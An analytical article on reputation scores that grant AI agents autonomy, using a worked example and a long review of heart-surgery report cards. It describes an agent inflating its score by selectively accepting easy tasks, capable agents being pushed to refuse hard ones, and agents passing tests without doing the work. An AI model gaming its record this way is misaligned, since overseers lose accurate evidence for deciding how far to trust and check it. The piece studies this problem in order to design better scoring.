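# Track-Record Scores for AI Agents That Can Choose Their Tasks

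## How a track record decides what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other software, sending messages and spending money. Whoever uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person looks at the result. One way to decide is with a track-record score, a number computed from the outcomes of the agent's past tasks and used to predict how it will do on future ones. An agent with a good score gets more freedom to act alone and loses it if the score drops, much as new employees do.

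The scorer, meaning whoever keeps the record and computes the score, can be a company that uses agents in its own work or a marketplace where agents with different owners compete for jobs. Researchers usually call the score a reputation. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, define it as the belief about an agent's ability that an outsider holds after seeing the agent's history. Actual designs use simpler arithmetic. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal assistants, updates the score at each periodic review:

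$$rep_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,rep_t + \eta\,\hat{s}_t$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ rates the latest batch of work between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets how quickly old results lose weight. With $\eta$ at 0.2, an agent at 0.80 whose latest batch rates 0.95 rises to 0.83. The same review then decides promotion, demotion and the agent's next budget. The rating is the product of success, speed, cost and audit results, which is meant to make it harder to game than a single measure. All four are measured only on tasks the agent did.

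A high score can raise an agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a person approving or checking it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so someone has to choose it based on some evidence. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, numbers the levels from 0 to 4 for agents that repair a large cloud network. At level 0 the agent suggests actions and a human executes them, while at level 3 it acts alone on approved kinds of incident. A high success rate is one of the conditions for moving up. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also requires a person's recorded authorization for a promotion.

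Much of the autonomy that agents have today is not based on a score. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. These users kept an informal track record of the agent in their heads. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaced step-by-step approval as the default in August 2026 for new sessions on individual and team plans, regardless of the user's history with the agent. A formal score is more useful when the client has never dealt with the agent before, as is usual in a marketplace.

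### The DeepMind proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a February paper from Google DeepMind, proposes how reputation could govern agents that delegate work to one another. In this scheme, an agent's reputation is a record of how reliably it has worked, which anyone can see and check. Trust is a client's own judgment, in the form of a threshold that the client sets for each job. An agent with a good reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task. Reputation and trust together determine how much autonomy an agent gets and how closely it is monitored. An agent with little trust would work under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. For routine, reversible jobs, a high enough score could earn an agent standing permissions. In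 fields such as healthcare, it would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. If its score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its access immediately.

Clients gain from this because they can spend less on checking an agent with a good record. Agents, or their owners, gain because a reputation brings in future work, and the proposal relies on that motive to keep them honest. The same motive also gives them a reason to inflate the score. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can easily do this by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

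They raise the problem as an objection to the most direct version of their scheme, a tamper-proof ledger that records the outcome, cost and quality of every completed task. The ledger prevents anyone from altering past entries, but an agent that picks its tasks can still have a misleading record even though every entry is true, because the tasks it avoids never appear. In the market they favor, clients advertise tasks and agents bid for them, so an agent can avoid a hard job by not bidding, without ever having to refuse it. They do suggest a penalty for an agent that accepts a task and then defaults: it may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. This discourages agents from abandoning tasks halfway through, but it also gives them another reason to be choosy about which tasks they accept.

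Task selection here means any choice, by the agent or the people who run it, that affects which tasks enter the agent's record. A company that rents out an agent and steers easy work toward it is selecting tasks, even if the agent never declines any.

Declining a task can still be the right choice. Tomašev and colleagues themselves want agents to question ambiguous requests and reject malicious ones. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is unclear, and found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The network agents that Malik describes hand an incident to a human when their confidence is low, which is surely what an operator would want. But Malik's criteria for promotion include the percentage of incidents resolved correctly without human intervention, and the definition doesn't specify whether the total includes incidents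 the agents hand over. Caution lowers the score if it does and raises the score if it doesn't.

### A worked example

Suppose a scorer offers two agents the same 1,000 tasks, 700 routine and 300 hard, and the scorer's data show which are which. Agent A takes every task and succeeds on 96% of the routine ones and 70% of the hard ones.

Agent B is weaker on both kinds of task. It would succeed on 94% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones if it took them all. B's one advantage is that it can tell which hard tasks it is more likely to complete. It has a 70% chance of success on 150 of them and a 10% chance on the other 150. The scorer has only the label "hard" for all 300. B takes the routine tasks and 30 of the 150 hard tasks it is more likely to complete, and leaves the rest.

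| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Whole record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, taking everything | 672 of 700 (96%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 882 of 1,000 | 88.2% |
| B, if it took everything | 658 of 700 (94%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 778 of 1,000 | 77.8% |
| B, choosing its tasks | 658 of 700 (94%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 679 of 730 | 93.0% |

A scorer who promotes every agent above 90% promotes B and holds A back. B's score is 15.2 points above its true average, although B did not get better at any task. Most of the gain comes from its task mix, the shares of easy and hard tasks in its record. Hard tasks were 30% of what the scorer offered but about 4% of what B took. The rest comes from hidden difficulty, which the agent can see but which is not recorded in the scorer's data. B used it to choose among the hard tasks, which raised its success rate on them from 40% to 70%.

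A longer record would not help. These scores are expected values, and with this many tasks, chance would move either one by about a percentage point. Ten times as many tasks would reduce this variation, but B's expected score would still be 93.0%.

The 93.0% is accurate as B's success rate on the tasks that B chooses, and it remains a good forecast if B can keep choosing in the same way, from the same supply, after its promotion. But B's coverage, the share of offered tasks that it accepted and finished, is 73%, compared with 100% for A. Somebody else has to do the other 270 tasks, all of which are hard. The forecast fails when the promotion changes which tasks reach B, for instance because the client now sends it everything and has stopped checking. B would then fail 222 of every 1,000 tasks, compared with 118 for A.

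The threshold also gives A a reason to refuse hard tasks. If A turned away 90 of them, picked at random, it would expect 819 successes in 910 attempts, which is exactly 90%. So a capable agent that takes every task has to start refusing some to earn the freedom that B already has. An owner who saw A lose contracts to B would soon realize this.

The example assumes that B can sort its tasks, and some theory supports this. Zhang and colleagues model agents that accept or reject jobs while weighing how a failure would affect their future income. They expect an agent's estimate of its own ability to be generally more accurate than its reputation, because the agent has private information beyond the public record. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated gig market in which language models choose which jobs to bid for and carry a public reputation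 for each type of task. Prompts that made the agents reason about their own competitiveness raised their average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%, which is evidence that such self-knowledge helps agents win work. But the market was stylized, with most task results generated by a formula, and the finding does not show that agents avoid hard jobs to protect a score.

### What the proposed remedies leave open

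Tomašev and colleagues suggest two solutions. In the first, an agent would hold a portfolio of signed credentials instead of a single score, each certifying a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. A client who needs a legal translation would look for that credential and ignore the rest.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of work addresses one weakness of a single score, which is that easy work in one field can pass for competence in another. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give an example in *AgentReputation*. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success. Another has completed fewer debugging tasks, with 88% success, but has also done 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. A system that used one overall score would probably pick the first agent for a new security audit. *AgentReputation* scores each kind of work separately, so the 500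 debugging tasks don't count and the second agent gets the job.

An agent can still choose its tasks within each kind of work. If agents A and B have separate records for hard tasks, both might show 70%, A from 300 attempts and B from 30. The separate record would expose an agent that took no hard tasks, but not B, which took a few. A client issues a credential only after verifying that the agent completed a given task on a given date to a given specification, so a collection of credentials contains no refusals or failures. The events that Chishti and colleagues log include an outcome and the strength of the check behind it, but they too cover only tasks that somebody did, so they also omit refusals.

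Counting receipts can mislead a client because an agent can raise its count by running many jobs at once. In the simulated market of Chiu and colleagues, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work when they had the capacity for it. On hard tasks, the count correctly ranks A above B, with 210 receipts to 21. But if B were offered 600 hard tasks instead of 300, it could collect 210 receipts from the doable half alone.

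The other remedy is to score how an agent works as well as its results. Tomašev and colleagues would add a transparency score, for clear and sound reasoning, and a safety score, for following set protocols. These scores can distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one, and careful habits may well carry over to harder work. But as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a model's written reasoning does not always match what goes on inside it. The larger problem for task selection is that both scores cover only the tasks an agent takes on. B could follow the protocols on all 730 of its tasks, explain every step, and earn full marks on both measures, and the 270 tasks it skipped would still not affect its score.

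### Fake reviews and cheating are different problems

Track records can also be unreliable for reasons other than task selection, and these problems need different defenses. Some records contain false entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found fake feedback inflating scores in a public registry of agents. An owner may also discard an agent's bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that a damaged reputation need not last when a new identity is easy to get. Scorers address both problems by tying records and reviews to identities that are hard to fake.

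An agent can also cheat on a task it has accepted by producing work that passes the check without doing what the client wanted. For example, its code may pass a standard test suite but not work. Chishti and colleagues address this with stricter verification and with test tasks that change, so that an agent cannot prepare for them.

Agent B does none of these things. One identity did all the work, the reviews are real, and each of the 679 successes would pass an expert's inspection. B would still have its 93.0% even if a scorer blocked every fake review and caught every cheat.

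### Why surgery is the closest precedent

People had this problem long before software did. The best-studied case is heart surgery. Some American states began publishing report cards that listed death rates by hospital or by surgeon, and some surgeons reportedly responded by turning away their riskiest patients. These surgeons closely resemble agent B. They have a say in whom they operate on, they see things at the bedside that never reach the state's database, and their careers may depend on the published number. Deaths are also hard to fake, so the main remaining question is who got the operation. Because hospitals and insurers keep records on patients whether or not they have surgery, researchers can look for patients missing from the tables.

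The vocabulary also comes from medicine and related fields. Selection bias is the error that arises because the tasks in a record differ from those left out of it. Risk adjustment compares outcomes with those expected given the recorded difficulty of the cases, so that a surgeon does not look worse for having sicker patients, which doctors call a harder case mix. Mandatory acceptance is a rule requiring a professional or an agent to take some or all of the clients or tasks that come along.

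A scorer of AI agents can often test an agent on a task and then discard the result, which a hospital cannot do with an operation. For example, the scorer can give B one of the 270 tasks it passed over, let it work on a copy of the files, grade the attempt and throw the output away. An attempt that is scored but never used is called a shadow run.

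## What bypass surgery report cards did to patient selection

Bypass surgery routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart, and New York was the first American state to publish how many patients died after it at each hospital. The state's health commissioner, David Axelrod, was worried about high death rates at some hospitals, and officials built a registry to help tell whether those hospitals gave worse care or had sicker patients. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) describes how it works. Hospitals report which of roughly 40 conditions each bypass patient has, such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks, and a statistical model uses these to predict the patient's chance of dying in the hospital. A hospital's risk-adjusted rate is its actual death rate divided by its predicted rate, multiplied by the state average. If a hospital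 loses 3% of its patients when the model predicted 2%, its risk-adjusted rate is 50% above the state average.

The state released results for named surgeons only after a newspaper sued for them. *Benefits and Hazards of Reporting Medical Outcomes Publicly* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the health department's account. The department released its 1989 hospital figures in 1990. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, the *New York Times* first received them with the hospitals numbered and got the names a day later. *Newsday* then sued for the figures on individual surgeons. The department resisted because most surgeons do too few operations in a year to have a stable death rate, but it lost, and *Newsday* published the figures in December 1991. Physicians were furious, and the state's cardiac advisory committee voted to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form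 that hid which surgeon did each operation. Under a compromise in 1992, the state pooled three years of results and named only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time. In November 1992, a Pennsylvania state agency published death rates for its own hospitals and surgeons.

### Why risk adjustment may not prevent avoidance

Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the incentive to turn away sick patients, because a death that the model rated as likely does little harm to a surgeon's rating. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), the most thorough study of the two programs, gives three reasons why surgeons may avoid sick patients anyway.

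Surgeons know more about a patient than the registry records. Two patients may both have diabetes on the form, though one has a mild case and the other a severe one. A surgeon who accepts the mild case and declines the severe one gets the same allowance for difficulty but takes less risk. Agent B used this kind of hidden difficulty when it took 30 hard tasks from the better half.

Weak surgeons have a further motive to avoid very ill patients, even if the registry records every risk factor. Dranove and colleagues suppose that skill matters more when the patient is very ill. A weak surgeon who operates mostly on healthy people will therefore have results close to those of a good surgeon, and readers of the report card will struggle to tell them apart. Similarly, agents A and B are 2 points apart on routine tasks and 30 points apart on hard ones. If each did only the 700 routine tasks, a 2-point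 gap would be weak evidence that one was better, because chance would produce a gap at least that large between equally good agents about one time in twelve. Chance would almost never produce a 30-point gap over 300 hard tasks.

Surgeons may also fear a run of bad luck. Even if the model predicts every patient's risk correctly, a patient with a 10% chance of dying adds about nine times as much variance to a surgeon's count of deaths as a patient with a 1% chance. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the list and ruin their reputation, while a lucky year brings no comparable reward. A surgeon who dislikes that risk will prefer healthier patients, especially when the published rate is based on few operations.

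### A group that surgeons could not select

To test whether surgeons avoided sick patients, Dranove and colleagues compared bypass patients with heart attack patients, a group whose membership didn't depend on surgeons' decisions. People whose heart attack isn't immediately fatal are generally admitted to a hospital, nearly always the first one they reach. Many of them are candidates for bypass surgery, and in 1994 about 16% of elderly heart attack patients had it within a year. Bypass surgery is usually elective, so surgeons have more say over who gets it. If report cards had no effect on selection, the health of bypass patients relative to heart attack patients should not have improved faster in the two states than elsewhere.

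The data came from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, and covered 1987 to 1994. They included about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients. As a measure of how ill patients already were, Dranove and colleagues used the cost of their hospital care in the previous year, and as a second measure the number of days they had spent in the hospital. They then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states:

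$$\ln(h_{lst}) = A_s + B_t + g\,Z_{lst} + p\,L_{st} + q\,N_{st} + e_{lst}$$

Here $h_{lst}$ is the average illness of the patients at hospital $l$ in state $s$ in year $t$. The term $A_s$ allows for lasting differences between states, and $B_t$ allows for changes that affected the whole country. $Z_{lst}$ covers features of the hospital such as its size, $N_{st}$ is the number of hospitals in the state, and $e_{lst}$ is the error. $L_{st}$ equals 1 where report cards could have affected decisions (New York from 1991 and Pennsylvania from 1993) and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $p$ is the extra change in illness that came with the report cards. New York's official reports did not include surgeons at first, so Dranove and colleagues also ran the analysis with 1993 as the starting year for both states.

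The pattern is visible even in the simple averages, which are in dollars of hospital spending in the year before admission, adjusted for inflation.

| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
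| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Heart attack patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |

With the controls in place, report cards lowered the average severity of illness among patients selected for bypass surgery by 3.74 to 5.30%, depending on the measure and the starting year. Severity did not fall among heart attack patients.

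The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.60 or 0.91 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in the hospital in the year before their heart attack. The rate hardly changed among those who had, whom Dranove and colleagues treat as the sicker group. That group's rate of angioplasty, the alternative treatment in which a doctor opens the artery with a catheter, fell by 1.50 or 1.72 points from 8.76%. Treatment was also slower, with fewer patients in either group having angioplasty within a day of arriving at the hospital.

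Sicker patients then did worse. Compared with healthier patients, their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points more, on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.82 points if both programs are assumed to have started in 1993, but it did not rise significantly if the earlier date is used for New York. Healthier patients did slightly better, with a heart failure readmission rate about 0.2 points lower. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients and society worse off in the short run.

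### How far to trust the result

The harm to sicker patients is large compared with the changes in treatment that could have caused it. For every 100 of them, there were about 1.6 fewer angioplasties and 2 more readmissions for heart failure, while the rate of bypass surgery stayed about the same. Even if each missing angioplasty would have prevented a readmission, that wouldn't explain the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a general caution about invasive treatment caused the rest, in ways their data don't capture. But something unrelated to report cards may also have harmed these patients in New York or Pennsylvania.

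They tested for this in several ways. With only the three neighboring states for comparison, bypass surgery rose by 0.98 points among healthier patients and fell by 0.96 among sicker ones, a clearer sign of avoidance than the main result. The extra rise in heart failure readmissions shrank from 2.27 to 1.57 points but remained significant, while the increase in spending did not. The heart failure result also held when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania their own long-term trend. Still, only two states had these report cards, so no statistical check can fully separate the policy's effect from whatever else happened there.

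The most common objection is to measuring illness by the previous year's hospital spending. In *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, a review by heart surgeons, Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) call this measure idiosyncratic and note that other researchers have also questioned it. About 70% of the heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so the measure treats them as equally healthy. One of them might have a badly weakened heart, which a surgeon would notice at once. Prior spending may also reflect how readily local doctors admit people to hospital.

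This makes the size of the shift hard to interpret in clinical terms, because spending is a crude measure of how sick a patient is. It casts less doubt on the direction of the shift. A crude measure will usually blur a real difference between groups. To create a false one, it would have to be wrong for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards were published, but not for heart attack patients in the same hospitals. Surgeons also could not make their patients look sicker on this measure by filling in the registry form more generously.

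### What surgeons and cardiologists reported

Surveys are more direct evidence of motive. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995. Of the surgeons, 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill bypass patients, and 59% of the cardiologists reported more trouble finding a surgeon for such patients. Few doctors trusted the reports, and 79% thought the risk adjustment was inadequate. Dranove and colleagues say the 63% accepted only healthier candidates, which is much stronger than what those surgeons reported.

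Burack and colleagues (1999), in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, sent an anonymous survey to all 150 heart surgeons in New York and received 104 replies. In the previous year, 62% of the respondents had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient primarily because of public reporting. (The review by Shahian and colleagues gives 67%.) Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year. The surgeons were also more likely to leave a high-risk bypass patient without an operation than a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Surgery to repair the tear is also dangerous, but the state didn't publish its results.

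Yet 70% of the same surgeons reported no change in their practice. The two answers could both be true if a typical surgeon refuses a patient or two a year and thinks of this as an exception. The answers could also be biased in either direction. Doctors who disliked the reports had a reason to exaggerate the harm, but turning away a patient to protect one's rating is embarrassing to admit, even anonymously.

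### The dispute over Cleveland

If New York surgeons were refusing patients, some of those patients should have turned up elsewhere. In *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes*, Omoigui and colleagues (1996) studied 9,442 bypass patients treated between 1989 and 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart center in Ohio. The 482 who came from New York were sicker than the rest. About 44% had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of Ohio patients and 37.4% of those from other states. Of the New Yorkers, 5.2% died, compared with 2.9% of Ohio patients and 3.1% of those from other states. Outcomes among the clinic's American patients had shown no such difference between 1980 and 1988. The clinic also treated more New Yorkers in the later period, about 96 a year compared with 61.

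Chassin and his co-authors rejected this reading, and the 2017 review by Shahian and colleagues sets out their reasons. The first report card appeared in 1990 and could hardly have affected referrals before 1991, so the "after" period began two years too early. The predicted risk of the New Yorkers in Cleveland changed very little between 1989–1990 and 1991–1993. Many of these referrals also followed long-standing regional habits. The 482 patients were 0.65% of the 74,359 New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in those years. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono were defending a program they had helped build or run, but their arithmetic is sound. Even if New York surgeons had refused all of the roughly 35 additional patients a year, that would be about one in 400 of the state's bypass patients.

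Shahian and colleagues also describe a nationwide study of Medicare patients by Peterson and colleagues (1998). Deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, as California Healthline reported when the study came out. Between 12.5% and 14.3% of New York's bypass patients left the state for surgery in the years before report cards, and 11.3% did in 1992. Those who left had much the same risk factors as those who stayed. Rejected patients therefore did not leave the state in large numbers, although a patient whom every surgeon refuses may go without the operation and would not appear in the travel figures.

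### More high-risk operations

The strongest evidence against widespread avoidance is that surgeons operated on a growing number of high-risk patients. In New York, operations on patients with a predicted death rate above 7.5% rose 73%, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while operations on low-risk patients rose 11.4%. In a later study of Medicare patients, Hannan and colleagues found that the number of New York bypass patients aged 80 or over rose 65% between 1994 and 1999. That study's data start after the report cards were introduced, so they can show only that avoidance wasn't getting steadily worse.

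California began its current reporting program in 2003. Between then and 2006, the number of bypass operations there fell by 26.5%, but the mix of patients stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that the patients' average predicted death rate was 3.06% in 2003 and 3.05% in 2006.

*Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes in practice* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007) examined all 25,730 patients who had bypass surgery at the four public heart centers in northwest England between 1997 and 2005. It compared the years before and after 2001, when a public inquiry called for outcome data to be published and hospital death rates first appeared. The number of high-risk patients rose from 449 to 547 a year, or from 14.1% to 16.8% of the total. The highest-risk group stayed about the same size, with 41 patients a year before and 47 after. The actual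 death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, even as the predicted rate rose.

Longer records from Massachusetts give mixed evidence on whether surgeons avoided high-risk patients. *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues, 2019) compared 39,400 bypass patients there with 1.8 million elsewhere in the country between 2003 and 2014. Average predicted risk in Massachusetts was higher than the national figure until 2007 and about equal to it afterward, which is not what avoidance would produce. But the share of patients that Massachusetts hospitals reported as being in shock, meaning that the heart can no longer pump enough blood, fell from 2.1% to 0.8%, while the national share stayed near 2%. Surgeons may have been avoiding these patients, or hospitals may have become stricter about using the label because a panel of Massachusetts surgeons and data managers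 checked every case of shock and often corrected it. The study describes its findings on avoidance as "conflicting and inconclusive."

### Patients missing from the data

Nearly all of this contrary evidence comes from patients who had the operation, so it shows how many sick patients surgeons accepted but not how many needed surgery. If 1,000 high-risk New Yorkers had been referred to surgeons in 1990 and 2,000 in 1992, the real counts of 804 and 1,391 operations would mean that surgeons' acceptance rate fell from 80% to 70%. If there had been only 1,600 referrals in 1992, the same counts would mean that the rate rose to 87%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because the registry covered operations and not referrals. Bypass surgery was spreading quickly at the time, so a large increase in referrals is quite possible.

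The count of high-risk patients also depends on what hospitals write down. If they record illnesses more thoroughly, or exaggerate them, some ordinary patients will be classed as high-risk. Surgeons can also be selective within the high-risk group, as agent B was with its hard tasks. Predicted risk in the registry could therefore rise even as patients became healthier in ways the registry doesn't record. If so, the growth in high-risk operations and the shift to healthier patients that Dranove and colleagues found may both be real.

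Dranove and colleagues found that the apparent effect of report cards depended on which patients they counted. When they analyzed only bypass patients, as earlier studies had done, report cards appeared to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point, close to the benefit that Peterson and colleagues had reported. When they analyzed heart attack patients, with or without surgery, the benefit disappeared and deaths appeared to rise slightly. Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the second analysis doesn't directly test what happened to other people considering the operation. But it does show that the death rate among bypass patients can fall without any improvement for the wider group.

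A small study from one of the hospitals in northwest England, *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008), followed 382 people referred to six surgeons for non-urgent heart operations in 2002 and 2003. Forty-nine did not have surgery, and in two-thirds of these cases the surgeon had judged the risk too high. More than half of the 49 had a standard risk score of 5 or below, which Bridgewater and colleagues would have classed as low risk, so the surgeons were evidently considering factors that the score left out.

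The refused patients were more likely than the others to have had earlier heart surgery (14.3% against 2.7%) or a very weak heart (12.2% against 3.0%). Earlier bypass surgery and very weak hearts were also the two risk factors that became less common among the patients Bridgewater and colleagues studied, while many others became more common. This suggests that surgeons may have been avoiding such patients, though better angioplasty may also have drawn some of them away from surgery. Waterworth and colleagues could not compare refusals before and after surgeons began to expect publication, as they had hoped, because the hospital had no computerized records for the earlier years. Some of the refusals were probably sound medical decisions that surgeons would have made even without publication.

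High-risk operations increased, so surgeons did not abandon high-risk patients as a group. Other causes of growth outweighed any avoidance. Bridgewater and colleagues similarly conclude that the effect may be smaller than people feared, but they accept that the patients who got surgery could have been a carefully chosen subgroup.

### Where sicker patients went

A very sick patient may well be safer if a less capable surgeon refuses to operate and a better one takes over. The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman, an early advocate of publishing results, raised this point in 1913, according to a 2017 review by Shahian and colleagues. He asked whether the most dangerous operations should go to surgeons still trying to make their name or to those who had already done so.

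There is some evidence that report cards had this effect. Dranove and colleagues used teaching hospitals as a stand-in for good ones. By the spending measure, bypass patients at other hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania were about 17% less ill after publication than before, while those at teaching hospitals were as ill as before. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals were sicker than before, and patients within each hospital were more alike, as would happen if doctors were sorting them by illness.

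Other studies fit this account. The 2017 review by Shahian and colleagues cites work on New York in which Glance and colleagues compared each surgeon's deaths with the number the model predicted. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths, which is 1 for an average surgeon, was 0.034 lower for every 10-point increase in a patient's predicted risk. Higher-risk patients therefore tended to have better surgeons, but only slightly. The data cover only 1997 to 1999, so the difference may have existed before the report cards were published. In California, Romano and colleagues found that after report cards came out, hospitals with unusually high death rates took patients whose predicted risk was about 25% lower. Either these hospitals became choosier or cardiologists sent their sickest patients elsewhere.

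Cutler and colleagues followed individual New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and found that those publicly identified as having high mortality each lost about five bypass patients a month over the next year, or 10% of an average hospital's volume. They lost only patients with below-average risk, while the number of sicker patients didn't change. This left them with a harder case mix, the opposite of what a hospital protecting its score would want. Their risk-adjusted death rates then fell by 1.2 percentage points, although hospitals singled out after a bad year often improve anyway. The unchanged number of sicker patients is good evidence that poor ratings did not make hospitals drop their sickest patients. The study cannot show whether surgeons across the state had become more cautious, because all the hospitals it compared were under the same reporting program.

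Patients may also have ended up with better surgeons because some of the worst ones stopped operating. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card came out.

Not all patients benefited from better matching. Dranove and colleagues think the time spent sorting patients contributed to the delays in treatment. Werner and colleagues, also cited in the 2017 review, compared New York with other states and found that report cards widened the gap in bypass surgery rates between white and Black patients by 2 percentage points, and between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4. Some surgeons may have used race as a rough guide to risks that the registry didn't record.

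### How much avoidance there was

It is reasonably clear that report cards made some surgeons less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and that less experienced surgeons were more likely to refuse. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain both the surveys and the comparison with heart attack patients.

The effect was probably modest. In the survey by Burack and colleagues, 62% of 104 surgeons, or about 64, had refused at least one patient in a year. New York surgeons operated on 1,391 high-risk patients in 1992. If the number was similar when the survey took place five years later, 64 refusals would equal about 5% of it. The true number of refusals is higher, because many surgeons refused more than one patient and some didn't reply. But the number of patients who went without surgery could be lower, because another surgeon may have accepted them. A few percent of high-risk patients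 is too few to stand out in statewide totals when high-risk operations are growing by 73%. It also fits a 4 or 5% fall in average illness, though the two figures measure different things.

It is much less certain whether patients were worse off overall. The case that they were depends heavily on Dranove and colleagues, who warn that they measured only the first few years and that later improvements in care could outweigh the early harm. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still lists both modest gains in outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases among the effects of public reporting. In their 2017 review, Shahian and colleagues accept that doctors withhold treatment because of public reporting, but find the evidence far more consistent for angioplasty than for bypass surgery.

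## Avoidance of high-risk patients in angioplasty

New York has published death rates after angioplasty since the 1990s, including rates for individual cardiologists. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania have also published results. (Most studies call the procedure percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI.) Several features of angioplasty could make cardiologists more inclined than heart surgeons to avoid the sickest patients.

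*The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) gives death rates of about 0.6% for planned procedures, nearly 5% for a STEMI (the type of heart attack most likely to involve a completely blocked artery), and more than 40% for cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood. A cardiologist who does 200 planned procedures would expect about one death, and five shock patients would add two more. Even with perfect risk adjustment, a run of bad luck could still hurt the cardiologist's score. This risk is large because each shock patient adds about 40 times as much variance to the number of deaths as a planned patient does.

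A patient having a heart attack doesn't have time to find another doctor if the first one refuses, as a bypass patient often does. The National Cardiac Audit Programme's *National Audit of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention 2020 Summary Report* (2020) shows that British hospitals treated 75.5% of emergency patients within an hour of arrival, excluding those in shock or on a ventilator. Cardiologists may also have to decide without important facts. Shahian and colleagues point out that just after a cardiac arrest, nobody can yet tell how much brain damage the patient has. The patient may die even if the angioplasty goes perfectly, and the death still goes on the cardiologist's record.

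Avoidance of high-risk patients seems more common in angioplasty than in bypass surgery. In both, a patient who dies without the procedure doesn't affect the published death rate, so that omission alone can't explain the difference. But a decision not to treat is easier to defend when so many high-risk angioplasty patients die even with treatment.

Part of the contrast may come from better evidence, since researchers can compare all heart attack patients, treated or not, in states with and without public reporting of angioplasty results.

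### Studies of treated patients

*Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues, 2005) compared 69,048 angioplasty patients in New York with 11,374 at eight hospitals in Michigan, which had no public reporting. In New York, 0.83% died in the hospital, compared with 1.54% in Michigan. But New York's patients were less often in shock (0.38% compared with 2.56%) and less often treated for a heart attack (8.7% compared with 14.4%). After adjustment for the patients' other illnesses, the difference in deaths was no longer significant (odds ratio 1.05, where 1 means no difference). New York's lower raw death rate was therefore mostly or entirely due to its lower-risk patients.

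Edward Hannan, who helped develop New York's heart surgery registry, objected that the state defined shock more strictly than Michigan did. He was probably right that this exaggerated the gap between the two states. In a national registry for 2011 and 2012, Boyden and colleagues found shock in 1.6% of New York's angioplasty patients and 2.4% of Michigan's. By then, however, New York no longer counted shock deaths in its published rates.

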